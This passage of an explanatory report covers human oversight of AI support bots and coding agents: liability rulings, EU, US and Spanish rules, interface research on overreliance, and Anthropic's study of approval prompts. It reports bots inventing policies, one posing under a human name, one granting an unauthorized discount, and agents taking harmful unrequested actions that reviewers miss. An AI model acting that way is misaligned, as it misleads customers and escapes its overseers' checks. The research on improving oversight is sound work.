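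Another German court rejected a similar defence from Google in June 2026. The case concerned the AI summaries in Google's search results, so it is only indirectly relevant to support bots. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) reports that the court did not accept that users can check the summaries for themselves. One reason, according to Tech Newsday's *German court rules Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews*, was that the summaries would lose much of their usefulness if users had to verify every statement. Google told Tech Newsday that this ruling is not final either.

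Neither Air Canada nor Aesthetify argued that it had shown customers a warning next to the chat, so their cases don't settle how much legal weight such a warning carries. The Mondaq commentary treats a warning as one of several facts in deciding whether the customer's reliance on the chatbot was reasonable. A general warning carries less weight if the bot works inside the customer's account, addresses her by name, gives a definite payment deadline and makes it hard to reach a person.

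A specific notice probably helps more. If the British business had stated above its chat box that the assistant could not grant discounts, the customer could hardly have believed the 80% coupon was valid. The same notice would not have helped Air Canada, whose bot misdescribed a policy rather than making a special offer. A company has to correct the answer when its bot makes that kind of error.

### Messages that start a legal process

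A company can also get into legal trouble when a bot's reply is true, as in the example of the disputed bank payment. In the United States, whether the customer's message starts a legal process depends partly on the type of payment.

Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers, lets a customer report an error orally or in writing. The report must identify the customer and the account and explain why the customer thinks there is an error. The bank may ask for written confirmation within 10 business days, but the oral report starts the process. Regulation Z, which covers billing errors on credit, generally requires a written notice that reaches the lender's designated address within 60 days of the first statement that shows the error.

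The same chat message might therefore count as notice under the first rule and not under the second. Mondaq's commentary cautions that whether a message counts under Regulation E also depends on the channel and on what the bank has told its customers. Under Regulation Z, the greater danger is that the bot tells the customer a dispute is open when it isn't, and the 60 days run out. A bank needs to decide before launch where such messages go, since a reviewer who reads the chat two months later may be too late.

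### What the EU AI Act requires

Of the two relevant articles in the EU's AI Act, only Article 50 normally applies to a support bot. It requires companies to make clear to people that they are dealing with AI. According to Klingebiel, this has applied since 2 August 2026. A bot like Cursor's "Sam", which answered customers under a human name, would now need a label in the EU, but a label would not have corrected the policy Sam invented.

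Article 14, on human oversight, covers only high-risk systems. The Act limits this category to certain products and sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. A company's bot that answers questions about deliveries and refunds is normally outside it, but if the company also uses AI to decide which customers may pay in instalments, that tool may well be high-risk.

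The European Commission's *Article 14* requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them while they are in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, override its outputs and stop it. The provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed, must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when the evidence is against it.

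That last duty is unusual because it concerns what happens in a reviewer's mind. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the duty is difficult to enforce and that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can add a warning to the approval screen, but the employer decides whether a supervisor has ten seconds or five minutes for each case. Article 26 requires the employer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority and to support them, but it does not specify how many cases one person may handle in an hour.

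These duties do not yet apply to high-risk systems. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an EU amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them (text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The leasing industry association Leaseurope gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

### What a financial regulator expects

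FINRA, which oversees brokerage firms in the United States, applies its existing rules to AI. Its Rule 3110 requires every firm to have a reasonably designed system for supervising its business, whatever technology the firm uses. For language models, FINRA's *GenAI*, part of its 2026 oversight report, adds measures that firms "may want to consider", including storing prompts and outputs, recording which model version was used, and having people review outputs and check regularly for errors or bias.

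Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) finds this advice on monitoring much more specific than the previous year's. The advice still leaves firms to decide how many outputs to review and how good the reviewers must be. FINRA also suggests that firms consider where to place human oversight of agents and how to limit what agents can do. A firm could follow all of this advice and still have reviewers who miss most errors. But if a customer complained, the firm's logs would at least show what the tool wrote and which model produced it.

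The UK's Competition and Markets Authority, which recommends regular reviews of AI exchanges, sets no pass mark for the reviewers either.

### The right to reach a person

Spain's customer service law, *Ley 10/2025, de 26 de diciembre* (BOE, 2025), prohibits companies from offering only automated service. A customer who uses a bot must be able to ask for a person at any point in the conversation. If that person's help is unsatisfactory, the customer can ask for a supervisor, who must respond in the same conversation or, if a transfer within three minutes isn't possible, on the same working day. In a dispute, the company must prove that it complied.

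The law covers basic services such as energy, water and transport, as well as companies above certain size limits, for example those with at least 250 employees. Financial firms follow their own sector's rules first. Companies have until 28 December 2026 to meet all the requirements, according to Kiwa's *Ley 10/2025 de Servicios de Atención a la Clientela*.

The time limit for reaching a person is ambiguous. Companies must ensure that 95% of requests receive an answer "on average" in under three minutes, which mixes a percentage with an average. Suppose 100 customers ask for a person, and 50 wait one minute, 45 wait five minutes and five wait half an hour. The first 95 wait 2.9 minutes on average, so the company complies if the limit applies to their average wait. If 95 of the 100 must each wait less than three minutes, the company fails, because half of the customers waited five minutes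 or longer.

In a 2023 paper, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau identified poor access to human help as a risk of bank chatbots. As the Mondaq commentary notes, the bureau expressly said the paper created no obligations or rights.

A right to reach a person helps customers who know that something is wrong more than it helps those who believe the bot. Moffatt phoned Air Canada before the trip, on the day of the chat, and asked how large the discount would be. The representative quoted a fare of about $380 for each flight. There is no evidence that they discussed whether Moffatt could apply after travelling, and the call did not correct the mistake.

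### How good a check has to be

None of these rules sets a minimum share of errors that a human reviewer must catch. Suppose two shops each require a supervisor to approve every refund above $500. One supervisor catches nine in ten bad refunds, and the other catches two in ten. Both shops would satisfy a rule that requires only that a person be involved, and their approval records may contain the same kinds of names, times and clicks.

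A shop whose supervisor misses more errors will face more liability claims, but only over errors that customers notice and pursue. Moffatt needed about 15 months to win $812.02, and few people would go to that trouble over a wrong grocery price. If the tool wrongly pays a refund, there may be no claim at all, since the customer has no reason to complain. To find out which kind of supervisor it has, a shop must measure the hit rate itself.

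## What should the interface show to staff and to customers?

A supervisor can approve a $1,200 refund with one click, but to check whether it is right, she may have to open the order record, search the returns policy and look at the customer's photo, each in a different program. If that takes four minutes and she has 60 refunds in her queue, checking them all would take four hours. With the same facts on one screen, she might need 40 seconds per refund, or 40 minutes for the whole queue.

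### People check when checking is cheap

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) studies overreliance, measured as the share of an AI's wrong answers that people accept. A supervisor who accepts 80% of the bad refunds has an overreliance of 80% and a hit rate of 20%. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it, whereas earlier research had often treated overreliance as a bias that people can hardly help.

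Five studies tested this with 731 participants, who had to find the exit of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit, and in the first study one suggestion in five was wrong. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the proposed path highlighted in the maze. A wrong path ran through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference. In the largest mazes, which take a long time to solve by hand, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Another group got the path as written directions, such as "left, left, up, right". These contain the same information but take much more effort to follow, and this group did no better than people who saw only the suggestion.

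In a study with 114 participants, overreliance also fell when a correct answer earned more money. This incentive can be weak at work. The supervisor may never hear about a wrong refund that costs the shop $1,200, but her manager can see a slow queue every day. Sensible people can also disagree about whether a refund is right, whereas a maze has one correct exit. The studies are therefore better evidence that effort matters than of how much a new refund screen would help.

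In 2019, Amershi, Weld and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, published *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*. Its 18 guidelines advise designers to make clear what a system can do and how well, to make mistakes easy to correct, and to make clear why the system did what it did. Most of this advice is still sound, but experiments with language models give reasons to be careful about explaining why a system did something.

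### Sources and explanations

A tool can back up an answer with an explanation, which is more text from the model, or with a source outside the model. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 participants difficult factual questions with prepared answers attributed to a fictional language model called Theta. Each answer was right or wrong, and came with or without an explanation and with or without clickable sources.

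Explanations made participants rely more on the answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. Sources increased reliance on right answers by less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. Both explanations and sources made participants more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question.

Cursor's support bot gave this kind of explanation when it invented a security rule. A customer with nothing to compare the rule with could read it closely and still miss the error.

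A wrong explanation can still help if the reader can see the mistake. In the experiment with Theta, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and participants relied less on those answers than on wrong answers with no explanation. Readers can notice a contradiction, like the path through the wall, without outside knowledge. But three explanations are too few to support a firm conclusion, and a wrong explanation that doesn't contradict itself gives the reader no such warning.

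Staff can also check an explanation more easily if it comes in separate pieces. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which people could verify an AI's data analysis better when the software split it into smaller goals and assumptions that they could edit. A refund tool could list the delivery date, the reported damage and the policy paragraph it relied on, instead of explaining in prose why the refund is justified.

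Showing sources has a weakness too, because people may trust them without opening them. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which visitors to a website asked any question they liked and got a short answer from ChatGPT with no citation, one or five. For some visitors, the software replaced the real links with links from other people's questions. Citations raised trust even when they were random, while participants who checked the links trusted the answers less. A link to the returns policy may therefore reassure a supervisor who never clicks on it.

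The shop can remove the click by showing the passage beside the draft, with the relevant sentence highlighted. Neither experiment tested this layout, but the maze studies suggest that it should help, because comparing the draft with the passage takes less effort. The software should copy the passage directly from the policy document, since a language model can also invent a quotation. The supervisor still has to judge whether the passage applies, because a genuine paragraph about customers who change their minds doesn't cover a laptop that arrived broken.

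### Marks of uncertainty

Software can also mark the parts of a draft that are likely to be wrong, or have the model express doubt in words. According to Kim and colleagues, studies have found that some of these signals help and others don't.

The way an AI tool words its uncertainty can affect how often people agree with it. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 participants answered medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less often and their own answers were more accurate. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

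Whether highlighting helps also depends on what it marks. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) tested two kinds of highlighting with 30 programmers. Highlighting the code that the model rated as unlikely brought no benefit over plain code. When the software highlighted the code that a programmer would probably have to edit, the programmers finished faster and made more targeted changes.

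Cursor's invented device limit was something a model was likely to write, so a highlighter based on the model's own probabilities might well have left it unmarked. Staff could then have taken the missing mark to mean the sentence was safe.

For policy questions, a more useful mark would report something that ordinary software can establish, such as "No policy document found for this sentence", so the supervisor knows where to look. She can't check a label such as "94% confident" or use it to find the problem. Even a good mark loses its value if it appears on nearly every draft.

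### Making people think before they approve

Another approach is to interrupt people with a cognitive forcing function, a feature that makes them think for themselves before they can accept a machine's suggestion. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and requiring doctors to consider another diagnosis before settling on one.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three ways of presenting an AI's suggestions in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), with 199 participants who made decisions about the nutritional content of meals. One design asked participants to decide for themselves before they saw the suggestion, another made them wait for it, and a third showed it only on request. All three reduced overreliance compared with simply showing a suggestion and an explanation. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance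 most.

Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that forcing also made participants less willing to accept correct suggestions. In the shop, supervisors would then stop more bad refunds but also refuse more good ones.

The method doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among participants who don't enjoy thinking hard. A supervisor who dislikes the extra step can presumably type any answer to get past it.

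Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested forcing questions with 214 participants doing writing tasks in which generative AI produced a plan and a draft. Before they could review the draft, one group had to identify unstated assumptions in the plan, another had to say how the result would change if a key step were different, and a third had to do both. A fourth group answered no questions.

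The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without increasing mental effort. Asking both kinds of question appeared to bring no further benefit and may have done harm. But participants found the what-if questions more helpful, so a company that chose by asking its staff would probably have picked the less effective kind. The study is a preprint about writing tasks, so it doesn't settle which kind suits refunds, but it is a reason not to add every forcing device at once.

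Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that asking for a person's own judgement first also leaves a record of what the person thought before seeing the AI's recommendation. If a supervisor enters a $300 refund and then approves the tool's $1,200, the shop can ask her why. But she has to work out the whole case to enter a figure, so the tool saves her little time. The method therefore suits a few large or unusual refunds better than the whole queue.

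A deliberate delay is easier to build, since the software only has to disable the "Approve" button for a few seconds. The delay gives the supervisor time but no new information, and she can spend that time looking at something else. Ten seconds on each of 60 refunds would also add ten minutes to her work. The shop could delay the payment instead, leaving her free to continue. If an approved refund waits an hour before it goes out, she can cancel it if a later message from the customer gives her a reason to.

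### Approvals of different strength

Some products require more human involvement for some actions than for others. OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser, in 2025. According to its system card, Operator asked the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences. It worked on sensitive sites such as email only while the user was actively watching, and it refused some high-risk tasks altogether.

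Asking users to confirm an action takes little of their time, but it is useful only if the screen shows enough information to decide. Requiring them to watch the tool work lets them check a sequence of steps that might each look harmless alone. It takes their full attention, though, so the tool saves them effort but hardly any time. A support supervisor could watch the tool change one customer's account details, but not issue 60 refunds in a row. If the tool refuses a task, nobody has to review it, but the company needs another way to get it done.

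Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents, has a feature called return of control that lets a person do more than approve or reject a proposed action. The agent sends the action to the company's own application before it is carried out, and a person can change the details or add information there. Suppose the tool proposes to refund $1,200 to a customer who would prefer a replacement laptop. With only approve and reject buttons, the supervisor has to reject the refund and start again, or accept a solution that isn't quite right. With return of control, she can replace the refund with an exchange. The hard checks have to run again after she edits the action, because she could make a mistake, such as typing $12,000 instead of $1,200.

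A company still has to decide which actions require approval. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, in its framework for agentic AI, suggests high-stakes or irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and actions that exceed limits set by users. Keeping the list short also helps reduce approval fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing the reviewer all the changes together. For refunds, the reviewer would then see several small credits to the same customer at once.

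They also warn about approving plans. They report that in another study, experienced software developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. But a supervisor who approves the plan "refund the customer for the damaged item" hasn't approved an amount or a destination, so the confirmation should show the exact request that will go to the payment software.

These product descriptions and recommendations explain what each level is for, but don't measure how many bad actions it stops.

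### Three months of reviewing an AI tutor

Experiments like the maze ones last one sitting, but staff may review AI outputs for months. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course through a three-month lecture period. An AI learning assistant helped 159 students with exercises in a chat window. The tutors read anonymised conversations afterwards and commented on the assistant's behaviour, and each had to review at least five a week. Students had 2,493 interactions with the assistant over the period, so the tutors skipped most of them.

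The researchers attended or followed twelve weekly meetings, held two rounds of workshops and collected four questionnaires. By the first workshops, after six weeks, the tutors could cope with the workload but found the task repetitive and didn't know whether their comments had any effect. One called the work "time-consuming for the wrong reasons".

In week 9, the researchers introduced six changes:

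- a filter for choosing which conversations to review
- a way to save a conversation for later
- an inbox with feedback on the tutors' own comments
- a page for sharing conversations with other tutors
- messages to students
- a revision of the assistant's instructions based on the tutors' comments, mainly to shorten its explanations and make its hints give away less

The tutors valued the filter and the sharing page most. The filter let them concentrate on conversations that interested them. The sharing page created a sense of community and gave them an official place to exchange anonymised conversations, which they had already been doing through private channels. In the questionnaires, seven of the eight reported a greater sense of mastery after the changes. The messages to students did less to bring tutors and students together, partly because students couldn't reply.

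In a company, conversations chosen with this filter can't replace a random sample. Reviewers who pick the conversations they find interesting will probably skip dull ones, which can include unresolved complaints.

The assistant's instructions changed only once in response to the tutors' comments, so the tutors still couldn't tell whether any particular comment mattered. An interface can show what happened to a comment only if somebody has acted on it.

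The tutors also lacked an agreed standard. One noticed a problem in one chat and then "the opposite" in another. The interface could show such disagreements, but somebody in charge had to decide how the assistant should behave. Similarly, if a shop has never decided whether to refund a cracked laptop reported three weeks after delivery, its supervisors will reach different decisions whatever the interface shows them.

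The study measured how the tutors experienced the work, so it doesn't show whether they caught more errors. They used the new interface for only about three weeks, with no comparison group. The tutors praised the sharing page, but seven of them rated their connection to other people as unchanged or lower afterwards. The researchers suspect the page made the tutors notice how little contact the task otherwise involved.

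In earlier workshops on AI grading by Faas and colleagues, participants responded better to reviewing borderline cases and the kinds of answers the AI tended to get wrong than to checking every answer. A refund screen could support this by grouping cases by type and putting those close to a policy limit at the top.

### What customers should see

Customers can rarely check an AI tool's answer the way staff can. EU law now requires a notice telling customers that they are talking to a machine, which gives them a reason to be careful but does not give them a way to check the answer.

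Telling customers that they are talking to a machine can reduce sales. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) describes a field experiment in which more than 6,200 customers received sales calls from a chatbot or a human worker. When the chatbot didn't disclose that it was a machine, it sold as much as experienced workers did. When it disclosed this at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80%. Customers who were told were curt with the same bot and considered it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

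This result may overstate the effect of disclosure in customer support today, because the customers hadn't asked for a sales call and the experiment predates current language models. The effect was also weaker among customers who had used AI before. Disclosing later in the call reduced the loss too, but customers who learn five minutes into a call that "Sam" is a bot may reasonably feel tricked.

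Telling customers that they are talking to a chatbot can also help a company. In *Trust me, I'm a bot*, Mozafari, Weiger and Hammerschmidt (2022) asked people to imagine service conversations. When the service was very important to the customer, disclosure lowered trust and made people less willing to stay with the company. But when the chatbot failed to solve the problem, people who knew it was a chatbot were more willing to stay. The conversations were imagined, but the results suggest that disclosure is less risky for a company when its chatbot can't solve the customer's problem.

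None of this helps a customer know which answers to doubt. A statement of the bot's limits does that better if it is specific and appears where the customer needs it. A warning at the bottom of the window that AI can make mistakes applies equally to opening hours and to a $1,200 refund. If the customer asks about the laptop, the bot can say, "I can't approve this refund. A supervisor will decide." In the experiment on medical questions, participants saw the phrases expressing doubt within the answers and became more accurate, which also supports placing doubt in the answer it concerns.

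Customers also benefit from seeing the source passage. If Air Canada's chatbot had displayed the sentence about applications after travel, instead of only linking to it, Jake Moffatt could have seen that it contradicted the chatbot's answer. It would have been better still if the airline's software had detected the contradiction and withheld the reply.

Customers who can't check an answer themselves can ask a person, but waiting to reach one adds to the effort of checking. Few customers will spend 25 minutes in a queue to confirm a return deadline, but many might spend one minute. A "Talk to a person" button should therefore stay visible throughout the chat, show the expected wait, and pass on the conversation so that customers don't have to explain the problem again.

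### Redesigning a refund screen

Suppose the supervisor in the laptop case currently sees the sentence "Refund $1,200? This request complies with policy", a confidence score of 94%, and two buttons. The screen gives her an answer but almost nothing to check it against. A better version could look like this:

| Element | Current screen | Redesigned screen |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | "Refund $1,200?" | "Refund $1,200 to the card used for this order" |
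| Customer's request | Missing | Her original message and the photo of the cracked screen |
| Facts of the order | Missing | Price, delivery date and earlier refunds, directly from the order system |
| Policy | "Complies with policy" | The paragraph on goods damaged in delivery, with the relevant sentence highlighted |
| Uncertainty | "94% confident" | "Not verified: whether the damage happened before delivery" |
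| Question to the supervisor | None | "What does this refund assume that you have not seen evidence for?" |
| Choices | Approve or refuse | Approve, change the amount or remedy, refuse, or ask the customer |
| After approval | Immediate payment | Payment after one hour, with a button to cancel |
| Result | Missing | A later note on what the warehouse found when the laptop came back |

The screen should show the evidence above the tool's proposal, so that the supervisor reads the customer's message before the proposed amount. The message must be the original, because a summary by the same tool could repeat the tool's misunderstanding. The order details should come from the order system, because if the tool misread the price, its summary would probably show the wrong price too.

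The uncertainty line shows the supervisor what information is missing, so she can try to find it. She can check the photo for damage to the packaging or ask the customer for another picture. The screen needs a button for asking the customer because, without one, a supervisor who is unsure has to choose between paying and refusing.

The question about assumptions should appear only for large refunds or those close to a policy limit. If it appeared 60 times a day, supervisors would soon paste in the same answer. The screen could instead ask the supervisor to enter her own figure before it shows the tool's proposal. It shouldn't do both, given what Ghosh and colleagues found when they combined two kinds of question. The assumptions question is better here because the amount is the price of the laptop, and the doubt is about the damage.

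The one-hour wait suits a card refund, which the customer won't receive immediately anyway. It would be a poor choice for a customer waiting in the shop for her money.

The warehouse note adds no work for the supervisor when she approves, and it addresses the problem that troubled the tutors most. If the laptop comes back with coffee in the keyboard, she learns something about her decision that the approval screen could not have shown her.

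## How well do people catch bad outputs when they are asked to approve them?

A well-designed screen lets a supervisor check a refund in 40 seconds, but only if she reads it. In August 2026, Anthropic published a large test of whether people read what they approve. The company was about to change the default in Claude Code to auto mode, which replaces most approval prompts with a filter.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

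A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in which they worked in a purpose-built environment and answered approval prompts. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Nothing dangerous could run, even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about their approvals.

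Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused the command. The filter blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Filter blocked | Filter allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that got past the filter, about 5%. The commands the filter missed were evidently no easier for people to catch.

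Testers also refused a smaller share of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more other prompts. The filter's rate stayed the same throughout.

### How far to trust the result

Anthropic published these numbers in a post defending a change to its product. The vendor ran the sessions, but Anthropic decided which results to report. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools on his blog, still accepted the main point because he thinks constant confirmation does cause fatigue. He also pointed out that the filter would still have let 11% of the commands through.

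With this many testers, chance could shift the 13.6% by only about two percentage points. The artificial setting is a bigger problem, and it makes 13.6% a poor estimate of the hit rate among people working on their own projects. A command that would be disastrous on someone's own laptop does little harm in an environment that will be deleted after the study, so testers may have been less careful than owners would be. However, being evaluated may have made them more careful. Nobody knows how large either effect was.

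The 89% is also incomplete, because Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for this study. A filter that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to show the planted prompt, which affects how to interpret the decline over a session. If the moment was random, the comparison is fair. If the prompt came after a fixed time, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest, and they might have missed the command even early in the session.

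Anthropic's second comparison, which uses real sessions from May and June 2026, is weaker. The company's safety software had flagged these sessions for review, and a model then graded the harm in each. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

These percentages don't account for how many sessions the software flagged. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and the software flagged 100 of the manual ones and 260 of the automatic ones. Each mode would then have about six harmful sessions (6.3% of 100 and 2.4% of 260), and the two would be equally safe. Users also chose their own mode, and those with the riskiest work may have preferred to approve each step themselves. A model did the grading, and if it misses the same kinds of harm as the filter, it will have overlooked some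 of what the filter let through.

The controlled study shows that most people in a stream of routine prompts can approve a plainly dangerous command. Owners would have to catch such commands more than six times as often as these testers did to match the filter's 89% hit rate. The study can't show how many bad actions real users catch, or how many good ones the filter blocks to reach that rate.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory study by researchers who had no product to defend. The 36 participants knew Python and had a clear reason to look closely, because they had to hand over working code that an AI agent had written. Each completed six tasks, and in two of them the code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't reveal. The instructions warned that passing these checks didn't guarantee correct code.

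Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a supervisor's confidence is a poor guide to how well she has checked. A hidden defect is harder to see than a dangerous command, so the 39% doesn't mean that these participants were more careful than Anthropic's testers.

### What people approve in ordinary use

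Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them click without reading, but users who read every prompt could also have a high approval rate. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who refused every dangerous command and no others would approve 99.9%.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes before it starts work, so they clearly don't approve everything. Plans are easier to judge than single commands because they describe in ordinary language what the user will get, and people reject them for reasons of taste as well as safety. The difference in rejection rates therefore shows that people engage more with plans than with single commands, but it doesn't measure how many bad commands they miss.

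In June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts switched off. If dangerous commands were spread evenly across sessions, a user who judged every prompt correctly would still miss a quarter of them.

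Turning off approval prompts can be reasonable. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users do so more often. But *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. Some have presumably stopped reading each request and watch the work as a whole instead.

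Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Sixty-four percent often did so for at least one type, 36% for access to the internet or connected tools, and 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files. The developers were volunteers rather than a random sample, and they reported their own habits, which some may have understated out of embarrassment.

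Developers who reviewed an agent's code carefully were not clearly more careful about approving its actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. Similarly, a supervisor in a shop might correct the tool's replies in detail but approve its refunds without checking them.

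All these numbers come from programming. For customer-facing work there is mainly argument. For example, *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?*, a University of Kent blog post, imagines an AI system that sorts students' requests for help. A member of staff sees a summary and can approve, edit or refer the case. When dozens of cases are waiting, approving is the quickest way to clear them, especially if a rejection requires a written reason. The post gives no data on how often staff approve cases just to clear the queue.

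### Why people miss a bad output

Approval fatigue, the explanation Anthropic emphasises, can explain only a small part of the failure. Each prompt interrupts the user, and because nearly every command is safe, she learns over time that reading one almost never changes her answer. The fall in the refusal rate from 17% to 5% fits this. But if all 1,053 testers had done as well as those who met the command early, about 179 would have refused it instead of 143, and some 870 would still have approved it.

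Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine, can affect even the first approval prompt of the day. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* distinguishes two kinds of error that result from it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong recommendation, as when a supervisor approves a bad refund because the tool proposed it. In an omission error, the person does nothing because the machine raised no alarm.

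The same article reports that wrong AI prompts have led clinicians in radiology and pathology to reverse correct diagnoses. Ignorance can't explain these errors, because the clinicians had already reached the right answer. According to *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, people also compare information from different sources less often once an automated system supplies some of it. A biased supervisor may therefore never open the order record that would have shown her the mistake.

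People also find it hard to stay alert for something that rarely happens. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Anthropic's study can't separate this from fatigue, because a tester who had approved 50 harmless commands was more tired and had more reason to expect the next to be harmless. To tell the two effects apart, researchers would have to vary the number of dangerous commands in sessions of equal length.

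In the programming experiment, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the agent's code had visibly failed in the task just before, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. A single good result may have been enough to make them less careful, although the 11 tasks came from only six people. Participants missed most of the hidden defects even though the agent's code was wrong in four of the six tasks, so the rarity of errors can't be the whole explanation.

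Even a rested and suspicious reviewer can miss a bad output if she doesn't know what is going on, a problem researchers call a loss of situation awareness. Suppose an agent has spent eight steps arranging an exchange for a customer and then asks its supervisor, "Cancel the exchange and refund $1,200?" The supervisor can't judge this without knowing why the exchange fell through. A short history of the case might help. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 58% of developers found it very or extremely demanding to keep track of changes across files, sessions or agents.

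### Bainbridge's irony

These problems are much older than language models. Bainbridge (1983), a cognitive psychologist, wrote about industrial plants where machines did the routine work and a human operator remained responsible for abnormal conditions. *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* quotes her as saying that the operator is left with two tasks, monitoring the system and taking over from it.

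Monitoring goes badly because even motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where very little happens. Bainbridge based this claim on experiments from around 1950. Taking over from the machine goes badly because operators need to understand the process, but people learn this by running it and seeing the results, and the machine now runs it. They also need to know the current state of the plant, which takes time to absorb.

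The machine returns the unusual cases to people, so their job requires more skill than before but gives them less practice. The blog post *Ironies of automation* (2020) concludes that such a system needs "a more, not a lesser skilled operator".

A refund supervisor handles a steady stream of cases instead of watching a silent control panel, so the old experiments on attention apply to her only loosely. The point about practice applies better. If the tool settles all the ordinary refunds, she sees only the disputed ones, and after a year she may no longer have a good sense of what an ordinary refund looks like.

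### Whether a person and a tool do better together

Companies often keep a person involved because they hope the person and the tool will do better together than either would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023.

Hedges' *g* puts results from different tasks on a common scale. It is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread), with a correction for small samples. On this scale, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

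The result depended on who was better to begin with. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews and to identify birds:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People overruled the AI on the reviews often enough to make the result worse. On the birds, they were better than the AI and improved further with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI, but their data can't prove it.

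Most of those AI systems predate today's language models. A follow-up by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier set. It also found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, because most studies didn't test the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, so some errors probably remain.

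Other evidence favours involving people. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites three systems in which people working with agents did better than the agents alone. People using such systems can correct errors and supply preferences or context that the agent lacks. The person in the bird example likewise brings something the machine doesn't have. This suggests that the advantage will shrink for tasks where agents improve and people have nothing special to add.

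For refunds, the averages matter less than what the supervisor knows. She has no advantage over software in comparing $1,200 with a $500 limit, but if she remembers that a whole shipment of laptops arrived with cracked screens, she may be right to overrule the tool. The follow-up also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this was a correlation across studies and doesn't show that dividing the work caused the better results.

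### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

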